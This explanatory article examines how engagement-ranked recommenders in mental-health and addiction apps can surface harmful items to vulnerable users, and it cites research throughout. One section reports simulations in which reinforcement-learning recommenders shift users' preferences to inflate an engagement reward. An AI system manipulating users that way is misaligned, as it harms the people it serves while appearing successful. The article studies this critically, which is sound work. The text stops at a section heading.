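# Engagement-maximising recommender systems and the risk of harm to vulnerable users of mental-health and addiction apps

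## What do recommender systems do in mental-health and addiction apps?

A recommender system is software that ranks the available items for a particular user and shows the highest-ranked ones. Online shops and video services use these systems to suggest books and films. In mental-health and addiction apps, they may recommend breathing exercises, lessons, messages, articles, other users or other apps.

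Suppose a person ticks "Depressed" when signing up for a mental-health or addiction app that holds 200 exercises. Few people in that state will read 200 descriptions, so the software scores all the exercises and shows five. No clinician has to review the five before they appear. Whether they suit the person depends on how the software computes its scores and what information about the person it uses. *Content Recommendation Systems in Web-Based Mental Health Care* (Chaturvedi, Aylward and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar sign-up question in Ginger, a coaching and therapy app with a library of more than 200 short activities.

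### Three ways of choosing an item

Content-based filtering matches descriptions of items to a description of the user. Suppose the developers score every exercise from 0 to 1 on three topics: low mood, sleep and work stress. A lesson on planning pleasant activities might get (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) and a bedtime relaxation track (0.2, 0.9, 0.3). A user who ticked only "Depressed" is described as (1, 0, 0). The software then calculates cosine similarity, which measures how closely each exercise's list of numbers points in the same direction as the user's. The lesson scores 0.97 and the relaxation track 0.21, so the lesson is shown first. In commerce, the user's description usually comes from past choices, so someone who watches thrillers gets more thrillers (example adapted from *A comprehensive review of machine learning algorithms and their application*).

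Such a system has only the health information that developers tagged and users entered. A "low mood" tag records what an exercise is for but not whom it might hurt. A tick beside "Depressed" could mean a bad month or the depressive phase of bipolar disorder, an illness in which depression alternates with mania, a state of abnormally high energy and little sleep.

Collaborative filtering uses records of what users did instead of descriptions of the items. The software keeps a table of which users opened or finished which items, finds users whose records resemble a new user's, and suggests what those users went on to finish. If most people who completed exercises 12 and 40 also completed 77, a new user who has completed 12 and 40 gets 77. Some versions compare users or items directly. Others compress the table into a short list of numbers for each user and each item, then predict a user's interest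 in an item by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. One of these numbers may well track an illness without being labelled as doing so.

The recommender in the meditation and sleep app Calm shows how little information about health a system of this general kind can contain. Selix and Lopez Soria explain in *Personalizing wellness recommendations at Calm with Amazon Personalize* that its model learned from the sequence of tracks each person played and from the tracks' tags. The only information it had about the users themselves was how long they had held an account, their favourite time of day for using the app, and their country. During early testing, the model suggested children's stories to adults because the stories were popular with younger users. The mistake was harmless, and Calm found it by surveying employees who had tried the feature.

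The third method, knowledge-based filtering, applies rules that experts write, such as offering the stress-management course to students who report exam stress above a cut-off. In *We don't need more apps, we need connection*, Apolinário-Hagen, Schobel and colleagues (2026) plan to start by combining rules with content-based matching on a platform for German university students. They regard this combination as safe and easy to explain. They would add collaborative filtering later only if students accept it, since it needs large samples and can favour whatever is already popular. The drawback of rules is that fixed cut-offs and stable preferences produce the same suggestions week after week.

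Rules are also the most direct way for a clinician to exclude an item, for example by writing "not for anyone with a history of mania". But a rule can use only information the app has. The student platform will include no questions about suicidal thoughts and no clinical screening, and it will tell students that it is not suitable for severe problems. Students with a high stress score will see general information about support services. Apart from that score, the platform would have no way to recognise a severely ill student who signs up anyway.

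Developers often combine these methods. Of the 51 studies in *Development and Evaluation of Health Recommender Systems*, 23 used hybrids, 10 used expert knowledge, 5 used collaborative filtering and 2 used content-based filtering alone. These are research systems, and commercial apps may differ. Many designs also use context such as the time, the user's location or readings from the phone's sensors. The same techniques appear in addiction care, and *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (2026) lists ethical concerns about persuasive design among their difficulties.

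### Engagement, and why developers want it

Engagement is measured use of a product, such as clicks, completions, session length and return visits. Researchers have no standard way to measure it. In *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps*, Linardon, Torous and colleagues (2025) found more than 40 metrics in 28 studies, which they grouped into tasks completed, days of use, time spent, number of sessions, and other measures, including click rates. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a session. In *Characterizing Behavioral Engagement in Smartphone Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, a session ends after five minutes without an action, unless a longer recording or exercise is under way.

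Results can depend on how engagement is measured. Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Digital Phenotyping for App Recommendations and Sustained Engagement*, compared people's ratings of their own engagement with an app to screen time from their phones and found no significant correlation. Only 47 people finished the study, so it could have missed a modest correlation, but probably not a strong one.

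Researchers in the field worry most about retention, the share of users who come back. Baumel, Muench and colleagues (2019), in *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps*, measured it for 93 Android apps, each with at least 10,000 installs, using traffic data from August 2017 to July 2018. They defined retention on a given day as the percentage of people who opened the app that day, out of those who had installed and opened it on day 0. The median was 3.9% on day 15 and 3.3% on day 30, when the median for breathing-exercise apps was zero. This measure is strict, since someone who opens an app every Sunday counts as absent on the other six days, but most users would still count as gone even after a generous correction.

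Those data are now more than eight years old. More recently, Adams, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Meditation App Engagement*, followed 668 people who started using Medito, a free meditation app, in 2024. Of these, 18.9% used the app on day 14 and 16.3% on day 30. The median user had intended to meditate for 300 minutes in the first month but meditated for 16. These figures are weak evidence that apps have become better at keeping people, because the participants had volunteered for a survey within a day of downloading and Medito is a single app. Trials overstate retention even more. A meta-analysis of apps for depression and anxiety, which HCPLive (2025) reported, put adherence at 61.8%, but its investigators warned that trial participants are more motivated than the general population.

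Developers of these apps have a good reason to pursue engagement. As Dwyer and colleagues point out, an app cannot treat people who do not open it. People may also need to use an app a minimum amount to benefit from it. *Engagement With Meditation Apps*, a survey of 536 users, found that only about 5% reported use at a level consistent with clinically meaningful change.

Engagement is also easier to measure than health, and it matters to the business. An app can log completions automatically, within minutes, for every user, while measuring health requires users to answer questions. The main business objective of Calm's recommender was to increase engagement, though Selix and Lopez Soria add that trying to hold people for hours a day would run counter to the company's mission. In a randomised test on new users, personalised suggestions raised the number of distinct days of use by 3.4% compared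 with both no suggestions and a list of the most popular tracks. This is good evidence that the system increased use, but Selix and Lopez Soria report no measure of the users' health.

It is also unclear who the engaged users are. In the Medito study, people with more psychological distress meditated slightly less (a correlation of −0.14). Yet in *Characteristics Associated With the Use of the Mindfulness Meditation App Headspace*, a survey within a large public rollout, people still using the app were more likely to report distress than people who were not using it. Neither result is conclusive, because the studies made different comparisons and only 2,725 of the 92,311 people invited completed the Headspace survey. A smaller study is more relevant to ill users. Of 17 psychiatric outpatients who dropped out of the app trial in *Reasons for non-participation and dropout in a longitudinal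 study*, six said that their complaints were too severe and five that the contents did not suit them. A usage log would not distinguish these patients from people who stopped because they had recovered.

### The case for recommendations, and the ethical concerns

If unsuitable content drives people away, better selection might keep them. Valentine, D'Alfonso and Lederman (2022), in *Recommender systems for mental health apps*, treat lack of relevance as a leading cause of low engagement and expect a recommender to help first by reducing the number of options. Depression and anxiety often impair concentration, so a long catalogue can overwhelm the people it is meant for, whereas a few suitable suggestions still give them a real choice.

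They also hope for something like a therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between therapist and client, which reliably predicts improvement in ordinary therapy. A well-chosen suggestion might make a user feel understood. Finally, recommendations could use people's own data to help them. In one example, a phone detects that its owner has been lying in the dark since 10 pm and is still browsing at 3 am, and the app offers a mindfulness exercise for sleep.

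Valentine and colleagues argue for all this rather than test it experimentally, and they say only that personalisation may increase engagement. They see greater engagement as a benefit because it gives people more opportunity to receive treatment that helps. They also cite research in which merely labelling an item as a recommendation made people more likely to use it. They list this as an advantage, but the label would also make people more likely to follow a bad recommendation.

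The first ethical concern Valentine and colleagues raise is how an app explains its recommendations. A bookshop can simply say "Because you bought this book", but a mental-health app that explains why it is suggesting a lesson on psychosis may in effect deliver a diagnosis by notification to someone who is alone. They advise developers to withhold a sensitive suggestion, or substitute a more conservative one, whenever the system has low confidence in it or cannot explain it adequately.

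A second concern is the trade of privacy for accuracy. Better suggestions require more intimate data, the law on such data is unclear, and commercial apps have often sold users' information without their knowledge. Too little data, on the other hand, can make suggestions dangerous. Here the authors turn to two standard measures:

- Precision = relevant recommendations ÷ all recommendations made
- Recall = relevant recommendations ÷ all relevant items in the library

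If 20 of the 200 exercises would help a given user, and four of the five on the screen are among them, precision is 4/5, or 0.8, and recall is 4/20, or 0.2. A more cautious system might show only the two exercises it rates most likely to help. If both help, precision rises to 1 and recall falls to 0.1. Valentine and colleagues prefer this trade-off in mental health, because an irrelevant item may do harm as well as waste time. Precision alone does not measure that harm, since the five-exercise screen scores 0.8 whether the fifth exercise is merely unhelpful or dangerous.

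Valentine and colleagues give two examples of dangerous recommendations. The first, which the psychiatrist John Torous and colleagues had reported, comes from a real app that suggested alcohol as a sleeping aid to people in a manic episode. The fault there is more in the app's content library than in its ranking, since the advice would be unsound however it was selected. In the second, which is hypothetical, an app infers from location and Bluetooth data that a user has seen nobody for some time, and suggests visiting a friend from their frequent contacts. That suggestion would suit many lonely people, but this user's friends all take drugs, and the user has been avoiding them to stay abstinent. Valentine and colleagues think such cases may justify collecting somewhat more data, but sensors don't record why a person is avoiding friends, so the app would need a way for users to tell it.

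Their last concern is users' control over past data. YouTube lets viewers delete their history and start over. In an app tied to a clinic, the history may count as a medical record, which patients are allowed to read but not delete. They propose a "detach switch" that would keep the record but stop it from influencing future recommendations. Someone who has recovered from an eating disorder, for example, could then stop receiving material about it.

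### Who is at risk, and how clinicians measure it

A vulnerable user here is someone whose illness, addiction or current state means they could be harmed by an item that would be harmless to most people. The three most important groups, which overlap, are people with serious mental illness, people with substance use disorder and people with milder depression. Serious mental illness is a disorder that severely limits daily life, typically schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or severe depression. Substance use disorder is the clinical diagnosis of continued use of alcohol or another drug despite harm. Milder depression is far more common than either, and many of the apps' ordinary customers have it.

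A user's diagnosis only partly predicts which content could harm them. *SafeScreen* (2026) argues that video recommendations that calm one person may disturb another with the same diagnosis. App trials offer limited guidance on the sickest users. Of the 169 trials in *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses*, 135 used samples with no clinical disorder or with symptoms below the clinical threshold, and 155 used samples without a second condition.

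For depression and anxiety, researchers mostly rely on short questionnaires. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) has nine questions about symptoms over the past two weeks, such as low mood and changes in sleep and appetite. Each answer scores 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27, and higher totals mean more severe depression. The last question is about thoughts of death or self-harm. The PHQ-8 omits it, so an app that uses the shorter form doesn't collect this information through the questionnaire. The GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) works the same way, with seven questions and a maximum score of 21. These questionnaires are fairly coarse self-reports and don't cover mania, psychosis or drug use, but they do measure symptoms.

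Developers usually have far more data on use than on symptoms. *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (McAlister, Jewell and Huberty, 2026) studied a chatbot inside a mental-health app and found that satisfied users were more likely to return, but left to future research whether returning benefited them clinically. A recommender, though, needs a number to rank by from its first day. A developer who sets it to favour the items with the most predicted completions has given it an engagement objective and is using completions as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for recovery. Completions and recovery may well rise together for many users, but they may not for people who are seriously ill, addicted or depressed.

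## How can an engagement objective select a harmful item?

A recommender that ranks exercises by predicted completions can put a harmful one first because its ranking formula does not include a measure of harm. This can happen even when the code has no errors and the developers have no ill will.

### The ranking formula

For each user u and item i, the software estimates how likely the user is to complete the item if the app shows it:

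Score(u, i) = P(u completes i)

The app then shows the k items with the highest scores, where k is the number of places on the screen. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, call this top-k recommendation and describe it as the algorithm of choice in many current systems. It comes with a mathematical guarantee: if the scores are proportional to the user's real probabilities of choosing each item, no other list of k items is more likely to get a click. The guarantee covers the click and nothing that happens afterwards. To take harm into account, a developer would have to add a term, for instance:

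Score(u, i) = P(u completes i) − λ × P(i harms u)

Here λ (lambda) is the number of completions the developer would give up to prevent one injury. A pure engagement objective sets λ to zero.

In an invented example, an app has 1,000 users, 50 of whom are at risk because of an illness, and its home screen has room for one exercise. Half of all users complete exercise A, but it harms 4% of those at risk, or two people. Exercise B harms nobody, and 45% of users complete it. The app shows A because it gets 500 completions and B gets only 450, and the calculation ignores the two injuries. With the extra term, A's total becomes 500 − 2λ, so the app shows B once λ exceeds 25. Most developers would presumably give up more than 25 completed exercises to prevent an injury, but they would first have to find out that A injures people.

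Ranking separately for each user does not solve the problem. If people at risk complete A as often as everyone else, A also comes first on their personal lists. Average symptom scores would also help little. If the two injured people each got 10 points worse on the PHQ-9, the average across all 1,000 users would rise by only 0.02 points, and an improvement of a tenth of a point in everyone else would outweigh that rise.

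*First, do no harm* (Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) argues that ranking by click probability amounts to assuming that all engaging content is suitable. The study simulated film recommendations for users who moved from stability to an acute suicidal crisis. Under conventional ranking, the share of harmful films in the top ten stayed at about 9% throughout, because the formula did not take the user's state into account. A language model judged which films were harmful, and no patients took part, so the 9% figure is not an estimate for any real service. The paper proposes adding a second step that reorders the list for safety.

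### What injured people do next

The example assumed that the two injured people kept using the app as before. In that case, the developers cannot detect the injuries from usage data, however long they collect it.

Some harms make people use an app more. Suppose exercise A leaves the two people more anxious, and each comes back for reassurance and completes 20 further exercises that month. A's monthly total rises from 500 to 540. An engagement objective then gives A a higher score because it harmed them, and the two would look like unusually loyal users to a developer checking the figures.

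Other harms drive people away, so an engagement objective partly penalises them. If the two people delete the app, and each would otherwise have completed ten more exercises, A's total falls to 480, which is still more than B's 450. B would rank higher only if each departure lost the app more than 25 completions. An objective that counts only same-day completions would not include this loss at all.

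Departures also change the data. If the developers retrain the system only on the 998 people who remain, the data include nobody whom A injured, so the exercise looks safer than before. The retrained model would also have no data from patients like those who left the app trial described earlier because their complaints were too severe.

Which of these patterns applies probably depends on the content. In *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025) matched content warnings on 306,111 works of fan fiction with readers' public likes, which averaged 150 per work. Works with a warning for pornography had about 35 more likes than expected if the label made no difference, and works with a warning for death had 40 fewer. Warnings about mental health made no statistically detectable difference. A warning does not show that a work harmed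 anyone, and these readers were not patients, but the figures are a reason not to assume that disturbing material always attracts more use.

### The feedback loop for a person who ruminates

The examples so far cover a single round of recommendations. In a working app, recommendations change what people do, and developers use the new behaviour to train the model that makes the next recommendations. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) divides this feedback loop into three stages: collecting data from users, training a model on it, and serving the model's recommendations to users.

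The loop may be especially risky for people who ruminate, which means thinking repeatedly and negatively about unpleasant experiences such as past mistakes. According to *Regulating Ruminative Web-browsing Based on the Counterbalance Modeling Approach* (2021), rumination prolongs low mood and draws people's attention to negative information. Imagine a man who has lost his job and lies awake going over what he did wrong:

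1. He opens an app that offers several articles, picks one about people who never recovered from a failure, and reads it to the end.
2. The app records a completed article. It has no record that he felt worse afterwards.
3. Overnight, the software updates its model, and his predicted chance of finishing similar articles goes up.
4. The next evening, similar articles fill most of the screen and displace a lesson on planning a walk with a friend.
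5. The articles lower his mood, and in a lower mood he finds them harder to pass over. He finishes two more, and the cycle continues from step 2.

A man who read the same article because he wanted help to recover would leave the same record. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), an audit of TikTok's recommendations, calls the line between consuming distressing content and seeking recovery "algorithmically ambiguous".

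Step 5 has experimental support. In *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, Kelly and Sharot (2024) gave 102 people two web pages to read, either very negative or neutral, and then let them browse freely for ten minutes. The negative pages lowered people's mood, and those who had read them then chose pages that were more negative, with an average negativity score of 0.034 against 0.026 in the neutral group, a small-to-moderate difference. This is good evidence that mood and reading affect each other over a few minutes, but it doesn't show whether the cycle makes anyone ill over months. In two larger samples, of 287 and 447 people, those who browsed more negative text reported more symptoms, but the correlations were weak (0.13 and 0.14). The experiment involved no personalised feed, and Kelly and Sharot raise the role of recommenders only as a possibility.

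The software's part in the loop has been studied mainly in theory. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's interest in an item as a number. The higher the number, the more likely the user is to click. The number rises by a fixed step with each click and falls by the same step each time the user sees the item without clicking. At an interest of 0, the chance of a click is 50%. If the step is 0.5 (far larger than in the paper's simulations, to make the change visible), one click raises the chance to 62%, a second to 73% and a third to 82%. If the user ignores the item the first time, the chance falls to 38%.

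Jiang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a user's interest in an item that keeps appearing eventually becomes extremely high or low. The recommender affects how fast this happens. In their simulations, interest became extreme fastest when the system always picked the most strongly reinforcing items. Random selection was slowest but still led to extremes. Better prediction, the usual aim of engineers, can therefore speed up the drift. The model leaves out boredom, friends and everything else outside the app that might moderate a person's interest, so it probably overstates how extreme most people's interests become.

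They suggest that a steadily growing catalogue would help, because the system could then limit how often each item appears. That would be hard in an app with 200 exercises. It would also do little for the man in the example if the new articles all had the same bleak theme.

*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) shows mathematically that users who notice how content influences them and cut back can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions. This may be hardest for the users who most need to cut back, because rumination makes negative material more attractive.

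Users also benefit from knowing which of their actions shape the feed. Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, held workshops with 21 people who reported depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. Participants could not clearly connect what they did on social media with what the feed showed them and how they felt. The platforms they designed for themselves included ways to give the system context for their engagement. A small group of volunteers cannot show how common the problem is, but the request makes sense because a click does not reveal the user's motive.

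Kovacs and colleagues found evidence against the idea that personalisation always increases exposure to sensitive material. For 1,000 users in each of two datasets, one of films and one of fan fiction, they compared the share of items with warnings in 100 recommendations with the share in the user's own history. On average, personalised methods amplified warnings less than random lists or lists of the most popular items. However, the study is a weak test of the feedback loop because no users reacted to the recommendations and the researchers did not retrain the models on new behaviour. The film model was also inaccurate, as only about two in every 1,000 of its top-ten suggestions matched a film that the user had rated highly in the test data.

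### When impulses mislead the system

Even without a feedback loop, behaviour can be a poor guide to what people want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps while hoping that the host will not refill it. A host who judges only by how much the guest ate will bring more.

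In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self, and the considered self's preferences count as the person's real ones. The user sees one item after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next without making a decision. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. The model has four quantities:

- p = the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which they call "moreishness"
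- q = the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more
- v = the average value of an item to the considered self, while it still wants more
- W = the value of spending the same time on something else

The considered self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user stays only as long as items keep hooking the impulsive self, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. These bring no value, and each costs W in lost time. So:

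Expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the considered self does not open the app. The table shows the effect of increasing moreishness, with illustrative values of v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
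| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

As a developer makes the content steadily more moreish, sessions nearly triple in length and the benefit to the user almost disappears. Then the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey" and note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often among the heaviest users.

Better content can produce the same early signal. Sessions average ten items if q rises to 0.9 while p stays at 0, or if p rises to about 0.83 while q stays at 0.8. The benefit is 20 in the first case and 5 in the second, but the platform cannot tell them apart by average session length. The platform in this model cares only about its users' welfare, so the problem could arise in a well-meaning health app as easily as in one that sells advertising.

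Even when content isn't moreish, it can hold people longer without benefiting them more, because it takes longer to give them what they came for. For example, someone might watch a series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. For the same reason, an engagement objective might favour a twelve-part course on sleep over a single good lesson.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that developers track both the number of users and the length of sessions, since long sessions among a shrinking group of users point to moreish content with little value. In a mental-health app, a few extra departures could be hard to notice because most users stop opening these apps within weeks anyway.

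The model is theoretical and uses no data from real users. It assumes that items are independent, that the platform does not adjust the feed during use, and that users can accurately predict whether a visit will be worthwhile. The last assumption is doubtful for some vulnerable users. A person in a manic episode, or one with a substance use disorder, may open the app even when the expected benefit is negative. In the table's last row, that person would go through 24 items on average, for a benefit of −9. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past use also changes what a person wants later. For these users, the model may well understate the harm.

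### Recommenders that change what people want

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that can change users' preferences, which Kleinberg and colleagues treat as fixed. Some developers train recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a total reward over time. If the reward is long-term engagement, the software can increase it by finding what a user wants or by shifting the user's preferences towards things that are easier to provide. Ordinary engagement measures do not account for such a shift. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could completely overwrite a person's preferences and still score well, as long as the person stayed engaged.

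The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose preferences were directions on a circle. Users' preferences started near 130 degrees, and the researchers made choices more predictable near 80 and 270 degrees, so a system could gain engagement by shifting preferences there. A system trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. But judged by users' initial preferences, the items they chose under the long-term system were worth −0.08, against 1.99 under the short-term one. The short-term system also shifted preferences, though less.

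Carroll and colleagues then penalised the long-term system for moving users away from their original preferences and from those they would have developed with random recommendations. Engagement fell to 5.28, but value measured by users' original preferences rose to 6.21.

The simulation shows that this can happen, though the researchers say they chose a set-up in which manipulation would be rewarded. They also assume a known rule for how people choose items, and use a model from economics in which people drift towards more convenient preferences. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

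The penalty would raise a further difficulty in a mental-health app, because treatment is often supposed to change what people want. Someone with severe depression may want to stay in bed, and someone with an alcohol problem may want a drink. A system that protected those preferences would penalise recovery. Carroll and colleagues accept that preferences should not stay frozen, and offer their measures as a cautious way of flagging changes for investigation. In a mental-health app, a clinician would have to decide which changes count as improvement.

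### Products that are dangerous only together

A developer could add a harm term for every item and still miss dangers that come from combining items. *The Users Aren't Alright* (Milton and Chancellor, 2022) describes a large online shop that recommended one product on the page for a second product that people had commonly used to end their lives. The paper names neither product. Each has ordinary uses, but according to the paper, the only use for the two together is suicide.

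Collaborative filtering can recommend a harmful pairing of products while working as designed. If people who bought one product often bought the other, the system accurately predicts that the next buyer will want both, and the sale counts as a success. Reviewers who checked each product separately would find nothing wrong. Checking combinations is much more work because even a library of 200 exercises contains 19,900 possible pairs.

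Milton and Chancellor's second, subtler example is a dietary supplement's page that recommended two other products people take to lose weight, without information on how the three might interact. The combination makes commercial sense, but it could encourage someone with an eating disorder to go further in trying to lose weight. Their third example is an online challenge that urged people to harm themselves. Earlier research had found signs that it spread by contagion through posts and comments on YouTube and Twitter. This is the weakest of the three as evidence about recommenders, because users also share posts with one another directly.

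Milton and Chancellor argue from these cases that recommenders are in a unique position to spread dangerous behaviour among people with mental illness, and that designers should treat safety as a goal in its own right. The standard measures of a recommender, prediction error and click-through rate, don't show what happens to people at risk. Milton and Chancellor present the claim that recommendations worsen symptoms only as a hypothesis. Their examples establish that such suggestions appeared, but not how many people saw or followed them. A single appearance is still reason enough to remove a pairing as dangerous as the first.

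### When engagement does track benefit

Defenders of engagement objectives reasonably reply that people often come back to things because they are useful. Kleinberg and colleagues agree that engagement can be a good guide, and prove that it works well when no content is very moreish and all content has roughly equal value. Suppose no item has more than a 5% chance of making the impulsive self want to continue, and every item's value is within 0.1 of 3. For a user whose best session is about five items long, maximising engagement then reduces the benefit by at most about 1.2 units out of roughly 10. A small library of short, carefully reviewed exercises might meet both conditions. Developers can look for warning signs by asking users how long they had wanted to stay, or by checking whether satisfaction falls as sessions get longer.

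Chee and colleagues give another argument for engagement. In their model, the platform never recommends anything harmful, but users who reject its suggestions may find harmful material elsewhere. Each click on a recommendation therefore keeps a user away from possible harm, so the list that gets the most clicks also causes the least harm. The developer of a well-vetted app could fairly say that a ten-minute breathing exercise keeps a user off a distressing feed for that time.

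That result depends on users' tastes staying the same. When Chee and colleagues modelled each choice as shifting a user's tastes towards the chosen item, ranking by clicks no longer minimised harm. Adding a harm penalty did not change the ranking if the system still treated tastes as fixed. In a simulation based on ratings of action films, users chose a harmful film 7.1% of the time under ordinary click ranking and 5.5% under a method that anticipated changes in taste. The second method also raised the click rate from 77.8% to 81.0%.

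The condition of equal value is also easy to misjudge, because it can hold for the average user and fail for a few. In the invented example, exercise A may be worth about as much as exercise B when averaged over 1,000 people, but for the two people it injured, it was far worse than anything else in the library. Developers would have to follow up people at risk as a separate group to find this out. If 4% of that group are injured, developers would need to follow 74 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one injury. If one user in 20 is at risk, they would have to recruit about 1,500 users.

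## Which suggestions are unsafe or insensitive, and for whom?

Penicillin cures many infections, but it can kill a person who is allergic to it. Such an allergy is a contraindication, a condition that makes a treatment unsafe for the person who has it. Psychological exercises have contraindications too. The invented example of exercise A assumed that we know how many people the exercise harms. Researchers rarely know this for a real exercise, but clinicians have reason to worry about several suggestions that an app could easily make.

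### Meditation and psychosis

Most people who meditate report no lasting harm, but suggestions to meditate may be unsafe for people prone to psychosis, a state in which someone loses touch with reality. *Psychosis Triggered by Intensive Meditation* (Galvao de Oliveira, 2025) describes a 31-year-old woman who had recovered from a drug-induced psychosis six years earlier. Three days into a seven-day meditation retreat, she began to see people's faces turn demonic and to hear voices. *Meditation-Induced Psychosis* (Joshi, Manandhar and Sharma, 2021) describes a 33-year-old man who became psychotic twice, both times after meditating. The second episode makes coincidence less likely but does not rule it out.

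Meditation may cause harm partly by turning attention inward. According to *Perspective on salutogenic approaches to persistent pain*, this can produce extreme physical arousal, distorted perception, flashbacks and even psychosis, particularly in people who have experienced abuse or other trauma. At retreats, long hours and little company make it hard to separate the effects of the technique from those of the surroundings.

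The evidence that meditation can trigger psychosis consists mostly of case reports, as *Mindfulness Teacher Trainees' Experiences (MTTE)* acknowledges. Case reports cannot show how common the problem is, because they leave out people with similar histories who meditate without trouble. Milder problems are fairly common. US survey figures suggest that about a third of meditators have had an adverse effect and about 10% have had one that lasted more than a month. Around 80% of those with adverse effects were still glad to have meditated.

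Clinicians also use mindfulness programmes to treat psychosis. Reviews cited in *I was trying to save the world* find that these programmes help, though more with daily functioning and awareness of the illness than with delusions and hallucinations. Patients meditate for only about ten minutes at a time and do not have to practise at home, so some researchers doubt that meditation explains the improvement.

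A recommender optimised for minutes of meditation would push users toward longer sessions. Most app users, like those in the Medito study, meditate far less intensively than people on a retreat, so the risk is probably greatest for the rare user with a history of psychosis who starts meditating intensively.

### Sleep restriction and mania

Cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia usually includes sleep restriction. A man who spends nine hours in bed but sleeps for six might go to bed at 1 am and get up at 7 am until he sleeps more soundly, then gradually extend the time. He is likely to be short of sleep at first, which could be dangerous for someone with bipolar disorder because sleep deprivation can induce mania or its milder form, hypomania. *Vulnerability to bipolar disorder is linked to sleep and sleepiness* describes a possible vicious circle in which bipolar disorder makes the brain's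 level of alertness unstable, a sleepy person compensates by becoming overactive and seeking excitement, and the activity leaves them with even less sleep.

Experiments and long-term studies support the link between lost sleep and mania, but it is much less certain that sleep restriction in therapy triggers manic episodes. *A new insomnia treatment service* describes a London clinic whose treatment manual advises against including anyone with a history of mania. The clinicians found limited evidence of harm and decided to admit patients with bipolar disorder who had no recent manic episode, did not have the rapid-cycling form, and stayed under the care of a community team for three months afterwards.

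Versions of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia (CBT-I) adapted for bipolar disorder look promising. *Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Insomnia in Psychiatric Disorders* found one randomised trial, in patients who were between episodes. Therapists combined CBT-I with work on regular daily routines and the body clock. Insomnia improved substantially in 68% of treated patients, compared with 29% of those who received only education about their illness, and the treated group had fewer manic relapses. The trial reported no adverse events, even though the therapists used sleep restriction. Swagemakers, Nugter and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility of group cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia (CBT-I) in bipolar disorder*, found a group version acceptable to 14 stable patients, one of whom dropped out. *Essential Information About Chronobiology and Chronotherapy*, a 2026 expert consensus,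 concludes that the adapted therapy can improve sleep and reduce relapse.

A history of mania seems to be a reason to adapt and supervise sleep restriction, but not always to withhold it. An app that suggests it without asking about mania neither adapts nor supervises it for these users. If a user then starts sleeping four hours a night and feeling wonderful, these may be signs of mania, but in the sleep diary they might look only like sticking to the plan.

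### Calorie counting and eating disorders

A calorie tracker counts the calories in each meal and compares them with a target. That may help someone whose doctor has advised weight loss, but someone with anorexia may treat the target as a limit to stay under. In *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours*, Eikey (2021) studied 24 people in a project on university women with eating disorders. The participants reported that the apps triggered or worsened symptoms by focusing on numbers, encouraging overuse and giving certain kinds of feedback. *Calorie tracking and energy balance* cites a clinical sample in which 73% of MyFitnessPal users with a diagnosed eating disorder said the app had at least partly helped maintain their symptoms.

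Evidence from broader samples is mixed. *Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology*, a systematic review, includes one study that found a fairly strong association between calorie apps and disordered eating (a standardised coefficient of 0.43, where 0 means no association) and another that found almost none (0.04). An association in a survey does not show which came first, because people with eating disorders may seek out trackers. A study that followed people over time found that more frequent tracking predicted more dietary restraint later the same day, but not on later days. In the small Russian study *Mobile Food Tracking Apps*, women's overall risk of disordered eating rose, while emotional eating fell and restrictive eating did not change. Trackers look risky for people who already have an eating disorder, based on their own accounts, but it is still unclear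 whether trackers cause eating disorders in other people.

Not every form of record-keeping is harmful. *Comparing a Tailored Self-Help Mobile App With a Standard Self-Monitoring App* (Tregarthen, Kim and colleagues, 2019) studied Recovery Record, a self-monitoring app made for people with eating disorders. Supervision may also help. In *Effectiveness and Feasibility of Self-Monitoring for Weight Management*, a planned trial of weight tracking for people with mental disorders, a safety officer will review usage data every month. Weighing oneself more than three times a day would count as a success under an engagement objective, but in this trial it will prompt clinicians to check on the person's welfare immediately. They will do the same if someone suddenly stops logging after heavy use.

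Return visits are just as ambiguous. *Impact Ambivalence* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies, with 23 and 22 participants, of people with eating disorders who looked at food content online. They looked at it sometimes because of the disorder and sometimes to help themselves recover. They quit when they noticed harm and returned when they hoped it would help.

### Drink and drug cues

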